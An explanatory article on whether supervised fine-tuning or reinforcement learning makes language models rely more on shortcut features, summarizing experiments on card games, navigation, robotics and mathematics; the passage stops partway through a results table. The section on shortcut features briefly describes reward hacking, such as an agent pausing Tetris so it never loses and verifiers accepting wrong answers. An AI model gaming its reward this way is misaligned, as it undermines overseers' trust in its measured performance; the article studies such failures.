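# Reward or imitation: which makes fine-tuned models rely more on shortcut features?

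## What are imitation, scalar reward and shortcut features?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining fits those probabilities to a very large body of text. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions or writes working code. Developers fine-tune models in two main ways, often one after the other. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation, training raises the probability of every token in a set of example answers. In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a single number as its score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

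Researchers disagree about whether imitation or reward makes a model rely more on shortcut features, which predict success in training but are not what the task requires. One view, often shortened to "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", is that reinforcement learning (RL), which uses reward, prepares models better for unfamiliar situations than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses imitation. The opposite view is that RL makes models rely more on shortcuts, because a single number contains little information. If a shortcut and real competence earn the same score, the score does not distinguish between them.

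### The two losses

Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to that answer. Training by imitation minimizes

SFT loss = −E[log π(y|x)], with x and y drawn from the examples,

where E stands for the average. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, so an example of 500 tokens supplies 500 separate targets. The examples may come from people, from a stronger model, or from an earlier state of the same model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, relate the method to behaviour cloning, an older technique for learning from an expert's demonstrations without any reward. It shares a weakness with that technique: the model practises only in situations that the expert reaches, so after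 an early mistake of its own it is on unfamiliar ground, and its errors can compound.

RL maximizes the average reward E[r(x, y)] over answers that the model itself samples. The reward often comes from a verifier, a program or model that checks the answer, and a program that prints "correct" has no gradient to follow. A small piece of calculus gets around this. Because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of the average reward equals the average of r(x, y) times the gradient of log π(y|x). In practice that means sampling some answers, scoring them, and moving each answer's log-probability in proportion to its score. Lambert (2026), whose textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the full derivation, adds that one can subtract a baseline from the reward without changing the gradient on average, and that doing so removes a good deal of noise.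 What remains after the subtraction is the advantage, A, and the loss becomes

RL loss = −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y drawn from the model's own samples.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the two losses in this form, where the gradient passes only through the log-probability, not through the sampling.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL method in many of the relevant experiments, uses the model's other attempts at the same prompt as its baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced the method, with 64 sampled answers per question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 2 of 8 answers are right and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage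 of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, however much or little the token affected the result. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions where nearly all the answers agree. For example, a single right answer among 64 gets an advantage of almost 8.

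RL that uses a verifier to check whether answers are correct is usually called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The original GRPO work instead used a learned reward model, a network trained to score answers.

The losses differ in who writes the answers, whether training makes bad answers less likely, and how dense the training signal is. These differences don't always occur together in intermediate methods. Rejection sampling, for instance, has a model write answers, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. Its online version keeps sampling from the current model, which makes it on-policy. In on-policy distillation, a stronger teacher model grades every token of the student's own answers.

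| Method | Who writes the answers | Does training push wrong answers down? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model | No | A target for every token |
| Offline rejection sampling | The starting model | No | One verdict per answer |
| Online rejection sampling | The current model | No | One verdict per answer |
| GRPO with a verifier | The current model | Yes | One verdict per answer |
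| On-policy distillation | The current model | Yes, token by token | A grade for every token |

When two methods in the table give different results, the cause could be any column in which they differ. *DeepSeekMath* compared such methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Online rejection sampling beat the offline version on two mathematics benchmarks, mostly late in training, when the current model had moved away from the one that generated the offline data. GRPO beat both. Its advantage over online rejection sampling could come from penalizing wrong answers or from grading answers more finely than right or wrong, since GRPO used a learned reward model and rejection sampling used only a correctness check.

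Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post by an AI company, uses chess to explain the difference in feedback density. RL is like playing without a coach. The feedback concerns your own moves, but you get only the result of each game and can't tell which move lost it. An RL episode, one complete attempt at a task, therefore yields a fixed number of bits however long the answer is. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, where every move is instructive but a novice will rarely reach most of the positions.

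Jiang and colleagues show that the gradient for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate examples, is a reinforcement learning (RL) gradient with an unusual reward. An exact copy of the example receives a reward of one divided by the probability the model currently gives it. Every other answer receives zero, even a correct one in different words. By contrast, an RL verifier that checks only the final result gives full reward for any accepted answer, however the model reached it. Either method can lead the model to rely on shortcuts, because imitation trains it to reproduce accidental features of the example along with the essential ones, while an outcome reward doesn't specify how it should reach the answer.

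### KL divergence and its two directions

Much of the argument about the two methods concerns how far each one moves the model, and the usual measure is the KL divergence. For distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), summed over all answers y.

KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on the order in which they are compared. Suppose P gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, while Q gives the first 99% and the second 1%. Then KL(P‖Q) is about 1.61 in natural logarithms, because half of P's probability is on an answer that is very unlikely under Q. KL(Q‖P) is only about 0.64, because nearly all of Q's probability is on an answer that has a 50% probability under P.

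SFT usually goes with the forward direction and RL with the reverse. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, derive both. Let π* be the distribution that the example answers come from. The SFT loss equals KL(π*‖π) plus the entropy of π*, and since training cannot change that entropy, lowering the loss means lowering the forward divergence. For RL they start from the version of the objective that includes a penalty for leaving the starting model π₀:

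E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

The distribution that maximizes this is proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the starting model reweighted towards higher reward. If π* now denotes this distribution, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π*). When the reward is 1 or 0, the reweighting multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so accepted answers keep the proportions they had in the starting model. If nine in ten of the starting model's accepted answers relied on a shortcut feature, nine in ten would at the optimum too.

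Forward divergence is "mode-covering" because it penalizes the model for giving little probability to anything the target does often. Reverse divergence is "mode-seeking" because it penalizes the model for producing what the target rarely does, but lets it omit some of what the target does often. Researchers also use "forward" and "reverse" when comparing the fine-tuned model with the starting model rather than the target, which causes some confusion. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the terms this way, as do Shenfeld and colleagues when they measure how far training has moved a model. RL also matches reverse KL exactly only when the objective contains the KL penalty, and Lambert reports that many RLVR runs now switch it off.

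### Shortcut features

The idea of a shortcut predates the fine-tuning of large language models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gathers examples, mostly from image recognition. Networks that recognized cows on grass failed on cows elsewhere because they had used the grass to predict the cow. A pneumonia detector worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

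In their toy case, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the training images, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network learns to classify by position, so it scores well on new images with the same layout but does no better than chance when the shapes move. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all fit the training data, and nothing in that data marks shape as the intended rule. They therefore define a shortcut feature as one that helps on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differs systematically from the training data.

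For a fine-tuned language model, at least three different things answer to this description.

One kind of shortcut feature is a misleading cue in the prompt. Geirhos and colleagues cite the language model BERT, which beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not". In such cases the label and the verifier, if there is one, are both right, but the cue happens to go with the correct answer in training. Since SFT and RL can both train on the same prompts with the same planted cue, this case allows the fairest comparison between them.

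Example answers can also have surface traits unrelated to their quality. Thinking Machines mention an earlier finding that a student model may pick up its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. This risk is specific to imitation, because pure RL has no example answers to copy. However, a model already trained with SFT may carry such traits into a later RL stage.

In the remaining case, the verifier wrongly accepts an answer. For example, a game-playing algorithm learned to pause Tetris so that it never lost, and Geirhos and colleagues classify this reward hacking as shortcut learning. Unlike in the cow and grass example, the error is in the scoring, so even a perfect learner would take the shortcut. RL is directly exposed to this error. Imitation is exposed only when the same faulty check selected the examples, as may happen in rejection sampling.

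When several features fit the data, the one a network relies on depends only partly on how well each predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate this predictivity from availability, which is how easily the network can extract and use a feature. They built artificial datasets with two hidden features. The core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time and the shortcut at most that often, and they varied how strongly the shortcut showed in the input. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and adding depth increased it. The bias also appeared with images in which the colours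 of a circle and a square carried the label. A standard image network relied on the larger circle even when the square was more predictive.

All of these networks learned from labelled examples, so the experiments show this preference only under supervised training and don't establish how RL compares. Hermann and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks favoured whichever feature was easiest to read out of them before training. If the same holds in fine-tuning, pretraining largely determines which features the model can come to rely on with little further training.

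### Three outcomes under one name

Studies of SFT and RL use "generalization" for at least three measurements. The first is skill gained on new tasks or new kinds of question. In *DeepSeekMath*, RL used only questions related to two English mathematics benchmarks, yet accuracy on the Chinese benchmark CMATH rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. The second is retention of old skills. Chen and colleagues separate this from learning by reporting both the "gain", the rise in accuracy on the task the model trained on, and the "drop", the average fall on other tasks. The third is indifference to a misleading cue, which neither the gain nor the drop measures.

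These outcomes are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. Lambert, summarizing *RL's Razor*, writes that on-policy data accounts for the difference in "generalization performance" between the methods, although the experiment measured how much a model forgot while learning a new task. A model could learn to answer from a planted cue, change very little otherwise, and keep all its old skills. It could also improve on a new benchmark that contains the same cue. Another model might forget half of what it knew and still ignore the cue.

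Geirhos and colleagues point out that networks with shortcuts often generalize widely, but not in the way people intended. For example, some image networks label abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence. To detect reliance on a cue, an experimenter needs test items where the cue is missing or disagrees with the correct answer. Ordinary retention tests seldom include such items. Shenfeld and colleagues measure forgetting with HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense that was not built around any cue in their fine-tuning data. A model could therefore keep its score on HellaSwag and still depend on such a cue.

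## What did the study behind "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" find?

The experiment behind the slogan included test items on which a shortcut fails. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on two tasks under one set of rules and tested it under another. The prompt always stated the rules in force. In all four versions of the test, further RL raised the scores under the new rules and further SFT lowered them. Other researchers have since reproduced the decline under SFT, but they have also avoided most of it by changing the examples or stopping SFT earlier, so the decline is weak evidence about imitation itself.

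### Two tasks whose rules change

The study used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open 11-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. In GeneralPoints, a card game that Chu and colleagues designed, the model is shown four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. Its answer lists the cards, then the number each one stands for, then the equation. Jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, a correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24 in training and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24 in the test. Every test hand contains at least one face card, so the model also has to calculate with card values above 10, which never appeared in training.

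V-IRL is a navigation task in which the model follows written directions through real city streets, choosing one action at a time. In training it turns by compass direction ("northeast"), and in the test it turns relative to where it is facing ("slightly right"). Both tasks come in a text version and an image version, and in the image version the model must first recognize the cards or landmarks.

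Chu and colleagues first trained with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using what they estimated to be equal amounts of computation. For RL they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method GRPO was derived from, which estimates the baseline with a second network rather than from a group of attempts as GRPO does. In the card game, a correct equation earned 5 points and a wrong answer lost between 1 and 3, depending on the error. After a wrong answer, the verifier returned a short message and the model tried again, for up to five verification steps.

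| Test under the new rule | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card-game figures are the share of hands the model solved in at least one attempt. The V-IRL figures are the share of individual steps it got right.

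RL's gains in the card game are small. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the experiment with 234 test hands. If the original test was the same size, which fits the text percentages, the starting checkpoint solved 27 hands and the RL model solved 35. Sampling error alone could plausibly produce that difference. The drop to 8 hands under SFT is harder to attribute to chance. SFT's decline also accounts for most of the gap between the two methods: 8.1 of the 11.6 points in the text card game, and 79.5 of the 90.5 points in text navigation.

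The 1.3% score in navigation probably overstates how much ability the model lost. A model that only got its turns wrong could score this low, because the example routes all open with a turn and repeated failure ends the episode. It would rarely reach the forward steps, which it could still get right because going forward is the same action under both rules. An accuracy of 45% per step is too low to be useful. Neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes in the image version under the new rule.

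### Changes of appearance

Chu and colleagues also ran tests that kept the rule and changed only the images, and RL's gains were much larger in these. After training on black cards, the model played with red ones. RL raised its success rate from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, the model navigated 18 routes in nine cities around the world. The starting checkpoint scored 16.7% (3 routes), RL 77.8% (14 routes) and SFT 11.1% (2 routes). The best earlier system, which combined two models and relied on careful prompting, had scored 44.0%.

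RL also made the model better at recognizing the cards in the image, and SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT overfits to the reasoning tokens because they greatly outnumber the tokens that name the cards. However, their reward subtracted an extra 1.5 points when the model misread the cards or missed a landmark, so the RL model received explicit feedback on recognition. The SFT model never learned the image version of the card game well. None of the learning rates they tried raised its success rate much above 30%, even under the training rule. The image results are poor evidence about shortcuts because they compare a model that learned the game with one that mostly didn't.

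### Why ignoring the rule costs nothing

In every training prompt for the card game, a king counts as 10. A model could read the rule in the prompt and apply it, or it could learn that K means 10 and ignore the sentence about face cards. Both strategies produce the same tokens on every training hand, so they have the same SFT loss and earn the same reward. Their outputs differ only when the prompt gives a different rule. The symbol on the card is thus a shortcut feature in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, while the task requires using the text of the rule.

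A failed navigation attempt illustrates the shortcut. The prompt listed the permitted turns as left, right, slightly left and slightly right, and the next instruction was to turn right to face northwest. A model that had gone through too much SFT answered "northwest" instead of "right", although both words were in the instruction.

RL gives the model no more incentive to read the rule than SFT does. If the model reads a king as 13 during RL training, its equation contains a number that isn't permitted, and it loses 2 points. Neither method penalizes the shortcut, so the training data alone can't explain why RL gained and SFT lost. Either the two methods affect the model differently even with the same data, or the experiment treated them differently in some other way.

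### What else differed

The experiment compares SFT followed by RL with SFT followed by more SFT. Without SFT first, RL failed completely in the card game. The model tended to ramble (in one example it began writing a Python program to solve the puzzle), and the verifier could find no answer to score. RL also failed to restore lost performance when Chu and colleagues started it from an overfitted SFT checkpoint, which got under 1% of steps right in the navigation test with new rules.

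RL training also gave the model several attempts and written feedback, while the main SFT runs used single prompts with ideal answers. In the text card game, RL's improvement under the new rule depended heavily on the number of verification steps. For the same computation, the score rose by 5.99 points with ten steps, 2.99 with five, 2.15 with three and 0.48 with one, the closest match to the SFT setting. The one-step result gives little support for "RL generalizes", though SFT's decline still needs an explanation.

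Chu and colleagues checked whether the missing feedback explained SFT's drop under the new rule. They trained another SFT model on prompts that contained earlier mistakes and the verifier's messages, and its score under the new rule still fell. They concluded that memorization comes from the nature of SFT, not from its data. That conclusion goes too far, because the new examples still used only one rule. They made the training format more like the test, but the shortcut still worked as well in training as it had before.

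With equal computation, SFT trained on roughly three times as many tokens as RL. RL has to generate answers as well as learn from them, so by the paper's formula each training token takes about three times as much computation. The extra training puts SFT at a disadvantage if its performance under the new rule peaks early.

The navigation task, V-IRL, also gave denser rewards than the single number per episode assumed in the information argument against RL. The model earned a point for each correct action and lost one for each wrong action, so the reward identified which move had failed. V-IRL produced the most dramatic results in the study, but they are weak evidence about what happens when a whole attempt gets one score.

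### Varying the rule during imitation

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested the shortcut explanation directly. They used two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the rule that changes is what the moves are called, which is up, down, left and right in training and numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols in the test.

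One of the study's tests used a "fake environment," in which the prompt gives the new rule but the scoring still follows the old one. A model that ignores the prompt should do as well as in training, while one that obeys it should fail. After ordinary SFT, Llama solved 71% of hands under the training rule, none when the face cards counted as 5, and 68% in the fake environment. It could still play the game but was following the old rule. Llama and Qwen both behaved this way in Sokoban. In the card game, however, Qwen kept some ability to follow new rules and scored only 1% in the fake environment.

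Lin and colleagues then removed the shortcut. In the card game, they trained on several values for the face cards, with each value stated in the prompt. In Sokoban, they gave the four moves new random names in every example. They also tried example answers that included a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer). The table gives Llama's results in the card game.

| Training | Training rule | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Fake environment |
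|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, chain of thought, one rule | 96% | 91% | 86% | 0% |
| SFT, chain of thought, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 0% |
| RL after a short SFT warm-up, one rule | 92% | 87% | 76% | 0% |

Varying the rule in training was enough to make the model follow new rules that involved familiar numbers, but it barely helped on Chu and colleagues' original test, where the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. Qwen showed the same pattern, scoring 71% when face cards count as 5 and 7% on the original test. This is probably because the original test combines a new rule with unfamiliar arithmetic. Both models also failed on hands that included numbers from 14 to 19, whether or not the rule had varied in training. A model could follow the new rule and still get nearly every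 hand in the original test wrong, so the evidence that a model ignored the rule comes from the fake environment, not from a score of 3.4% alone.

Chain-of-thought examples solved both problems in the card game, even with a single rule. Perhaps the reasoning lets the model restate the rule before applying it. These examples were not enough in Sokoban, where Llama scored between 21% and 43% on the three renamed versions when the examples used fixed names for the moves, and at least 95% when the names varied. Penalties that kept the model close to its starting point also weakened the shortcut in some runs, but they usually made the model somewhat worse at the task.

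These results show that SFT can learn to follow a changed rule, but not that it can do so without help from RL. Lin and colleagues first trained another model, Qwen3-8B, with RL on the same tasks, then used only its correct answers as the chain-of-thought examples. The SFT model may therefore have been imitating a strategy that RL found. The comparison also trains RL on only one rule, so it doesn't show how RL would do with varied rules. In Sokoban, the RL version of Llama is a weak baseline because it reached just 43% even under the training rule. The fair comparison in the table is between SFT with chain of thought and RL, both trained on one rule, and SFT does slightly better.

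RL on a fixed rule can also make a model worse under a different rule. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports a similar test on models that read images of board games, with a standard rule and an inverse one. After training on one rule, both the SFT and RLVR models did better than the original model under that rule and worse under the other, though RLVR's loss was smaller. Chu and colleagues could not have seen such a loss in their own RL runs, because their baseline checkpoint had already been trained with SFT on the fixed rule. When training covered both rules, both methods improved performance on two games left out of training, RLVR more under the standard rule and SFT more under the inverse.

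### Following SFT checkpoint by checkpoint

Jin and colleagues used the same card game and single training rule, but saved checkpoints throughout SFT. They measured each checkpoint's accuracy under both the training rule and the new rule, and started separate RL runs from many of them. For the Llama model that Chu and colleagues had used, accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then declined. Accuracy under the training rule kept rising, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the decline. In one SFT run, accuracy under the training rule rose from 24.8% at checkpoint 100 to 76.1% at checkpoint 1,200, while accuracy under the new rule fell from 16.2% to 4.7%.

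Their explanation for the peak is easiest to see as a product. Leaving aside lucky errors,

P(solving a hand) = P(right card values) × P(right equation, given the right values).

SFT raises the second factor by improving the arithmetic, while training on a fixed rule lowers the first. Accuracy under the new rule rises while the arithmetic gains have the larger effect, then falls once reliance on the shortcut outweighs them. Jin and colleagues' own error counts don't show a steady rise in wrong numbers before the peak. Lin and colleagues' results support this explanation better. They measured how often a model applied the stated card values in a legal equation, and for Llama that share dropped quickly during SFT.

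RL helped only when it started from the middle of this curve. For Llama, it raised accuracy under the new rule when started between about checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to too little variation in the rewards, because the advantages carry little useful signal when nearly every attempt gets the same score.

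The clearest results come from a second sweep, which used Qwen-2.5-7B and ran GRPO from 16 starting checkpoints. RL improved accuracy under the new rule when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and reduced it when it started from any of the other eight. The largest gain was from 14.1% to 19.7%, and the largest loss was from 18.0% to 8.6%. The best score after any RL run, 19.7%, was the same as SFT alone had reached at checkpoint 100. Jin and colleagues propose a new slogan, "SFT forgets, RL recovers".

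The early SFT peak somewhat overstates how well SFT performs. Jin and colleagues found it by scoring many checkpoints on the test itself and picking the best, which favours lucky scores, and a developer without test items for the new rule couldn't have found it. The peak still undermines the original comparison, because Chu and colleagues measured RL against SFT that had continued long past its best point, and RL's advantage came largely from repairing damage done by the earlier SFT.

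It is less clear what RL repairs. A higher score under the new rule could mean that the model is using the rule again or that it has become better at arithmetic, and the RL sweeps don't separate the two. Jin and colleagues looked for an answer in the weights. One can split each weight matrix into directions, called singular vectors, and the strength of each direction. Putting back the strengths from an earlier checkpoint changed almost nothing, but putting back some of the directions restored much of Llama's lost performance under the new rule. Qwen's performance changed much less. They then tried SFT that leaves the most important directions unchanged. At checkpoint 1,200, this gave 7.7% under the new rule instead of 4.7%, a difference of seven hands out of 234, and barely lowered the score under the training rule.

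They also tried a more realistic pipeline, with SFT on general reasoning examples, RL on mathematics problems, and a set of unrelated benchmarks as the OOD test. Qwen-2.5-7B's average fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT and recovered to 54.6 after RL. The 3B model's average fell from 46.4 to 42.0, then rose to 43.6. Both models scored highest before any SFT, so these figures measure how well they kept old skills, not whether they learned a transferable rule or a shortcut. RL without SFT also lowered scores. After 400 steps of it, Qwen-2.5-7B had dropped from 33.9 to 15.2 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 74.5 to 6.5 on a safety benchmark.

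Another possible explanation for the gap is the difficulty of the training examples. SFT gives equal weight to every example, including those far beyond the model's ability, whereas RL in effect gives more weight to some levels of difficulty than others. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that removing the hard examples was enough for SFT to outperform RL on out-of-distribution tests with vision-language models. If this holds more widely, RL's apparent robustness comes partly from which questions it learns from.

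Card games and street directions are also a narrow basis for a general claim. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that the "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" framing began with synthetic tasks, and that many later comparisons measured whether models kept old abilities, not whether they gained new ones. The dispute has since moved to mathematical reasoning and long chain-of-thought examples. In that setting, Hou, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) that SFT generalized about as well as RL when it trained on as many sampled answers as RL did, and better than RL when those answers came from a suitable mix of two models.

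## Does RL still generalize better when imitation is trained well?

RL's lead over SFT shrinks when SFT uses better examples and longer training, and on reasoning tasks SFT sometimes comes out ahead. Studies of mathematics, robot control and language puzzles have all found that RL generalizes better to new situations. But the best-known comparison in mathematics stopped SFT early. Training longer on checked solutions removed most of SFT's weakness in new situations, and leaving out examples far beyond the model's ability did the same in image tasks. RL keeps a clear lead in robot control, mainly when the robot or the objects are in unusual positions. None of these studies deliberately added a misleading cue to the training data, so they are better evidence about transfer than about shortcuts.

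### Transfer from mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, on the same math problems with either SFT or RL, then tested both versions on other subjects. For SFT, they used solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those that reached the right answer. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers.

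| Benchmark | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

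RL and SFT did about equally well in mathematics, science and planning. RL did better in programming and in tasks that need little reasoning, where SFT made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning.

Some of that damage probably affected the form of the answers more than the knowledge behind them. HaluEval questions usually require a yes or no, so guessing would score around 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model mostly failed to give answers the scoring program could parse. That failure still matters, but it is a different problem from relying on a shortcut.

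Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 publicly available models and found the same pattern. They used a "transferability index", which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. The index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small. They trained another SFT model on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its long reasoning mode switched off. That model's index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5%, against 79.6% for RL, even though its programming score fell. Nearly all of the 741.5% comes from one planning benchmark where the starting model scored very low, so the individual scores are a safer guide.

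### Robots in unfamiliar positions

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, using OpenVLA, a model that receives a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements as tokens. The simulated robot had to pick up an object and put it in a container. Training varied the table, the object and the positions. The tests introduced new tables, visual textures, objects, containers, instruction phrasings, and starting positions for the robot and the objects. In one test, the object moved partway through the attempt.

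Both methods began from a model that had already learned from 140 demonstrations. RL then did much better than SFT when positions changed, moderately better with new objects and instructions, and about the same when only the appearance changed. This result depended on the RL algorithm, since PPO worked well but GRPO, the usual choice for language models, learned little. The reward also tracked progress through the stages of the task, which gave the model more feedback than a single reward at the end would have.

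Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, put the original study's average OOD success rate at about 0.75 for RL and 0.55 for SFT. When they repeated the experiment, they trained a better SFT model with 2,000 demonstrations instead of 16,000 and 7,500 training steps instead of 60,000. Their SFT model reached 0.62 and their RL model 0.77, so the gap fell from about 0.20 to 0.15.

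| Training | Familiar conditions | New positions | New objects and wording | New appearance | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| RL, 1 million steps | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| RL, 2 million steps | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| SFT, then RL for 1 million steps | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| RL with a penalty for leaving the SFT model, 1 million steps | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

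Most of RL's lead comes from the tests with new positions. A simple explanation is that expert demonstrations rarely include a badly missed grasp, whereas a model that trains on its own attempts misses often and learns what to do after a miss. On-policy training would have this advantage even if the SFT model had not learned a misleading cue.

The size of the lead also depends on how long each method trains. After 1 million steps, plain RL was barely ahead of SFT on the OOD average and behind it in familiar conditions. A combination of the two methods worked best at that training length. It started RL without SFT's adjustments but penalized the model early in training for differing from the SFT model, and it did as well as plain RL trained for twice as many steps. RL that started from the SFT model stayed poor at new positions.

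*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a robotics experiment in which RL after imitation hardly improved generalization. The RL stage rewarded success on the training instructions and scenes. Afterwards, the standard model was within 4 points of its earlier score on every "Swap" and "Task" generalization test. Changing the imitation examples made a much larger difference. In one group of tasks, it raised the two weakest scores from 22.4% and 16.8% to 68.6% and 39.0%, with the same RL stage afterwards in both cases. A robot that repeats a familiar movement in a familiar scene still earns the reward, so this kind of RL does little to discourage that behavior.

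### New combinations of familiar parts

Language puzzles help researchers study one possible shortcut, copying common fragments of the training answers. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, used four datasets whose test questions recombine pieces the model saw in training. In SCAN, for example, the command "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. A model might see "jump twice" and "turn left" in separate training commands and have to combine them in the test.

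RL did better than SFT on every dataset. On SCAN's test of longer commands, Llama-3.1-8B scored 11.9% after SFT and 18.5% after GRPO with a simple right-or-wrong reward. Adding partial credit for using the right pieces in the right pattern raised this to 23.4%. In every other comparison, across two models, GRPO with the right-or-wrong reward beat SFT by 0.3 to 4.3 points. The RL models began with an SFT warm-up because RL alone was unstable, so they may have had more total training.

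The gap almost disappeared when each model had ten attempts. On the longer SCAN commands, SFT and GRPO with the right-or-wrong reward each produced at least one correct answer for 23.8% of the questions, and GRPO with partial credit did so for 24.4%. RL had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce.

Fu and Liu checked for copying by looking at the wrong answers on two of the datasets. They split each answer into overlapping runs of three tokens, removed any that also appeared in the correct answer, and counted how often the rest appeared in the training data. The SFT models' wrong answers contained more of the common runs than the RL models' did. This fits the idea that SFT encourages a model to repeat familiar fragments instead of following the question. The evidence is only suggestive, because the count covers only wrong answers and the two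 methods get different questions wrong.

### Longer training on checked solutions

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* poses the strongest challenge to the results in mathematics. It tested whether SFT had simply stopped too early. The experiment started from the same model as Huan and colleagues and trained it on 20,480 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B again wrote the solutions, including its long reasoning, and a program checked the final answers.

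After one epoch (a single pass through the examples), SFT again looked weak outside mathematics. The programming score rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%, and the instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. The researchers then trained for eight epochs and tested the model along the way. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training step | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Average length of a LiveCodeBench answer |
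|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 64.2% | 800 tokens |
| 20 | 15.5% | 35.6% | 14,700 tokens |
| 40 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 21,400 tokens |
| 80 (one epoch) | 42.0% | 58.2% | 18,800 tokens |
| 320 (four epochs) | 53.3% | 65.9% | 13,400 tokens |
| 640 (eight epochs) | 54.5% | 68.4% | 12,600 tokens |

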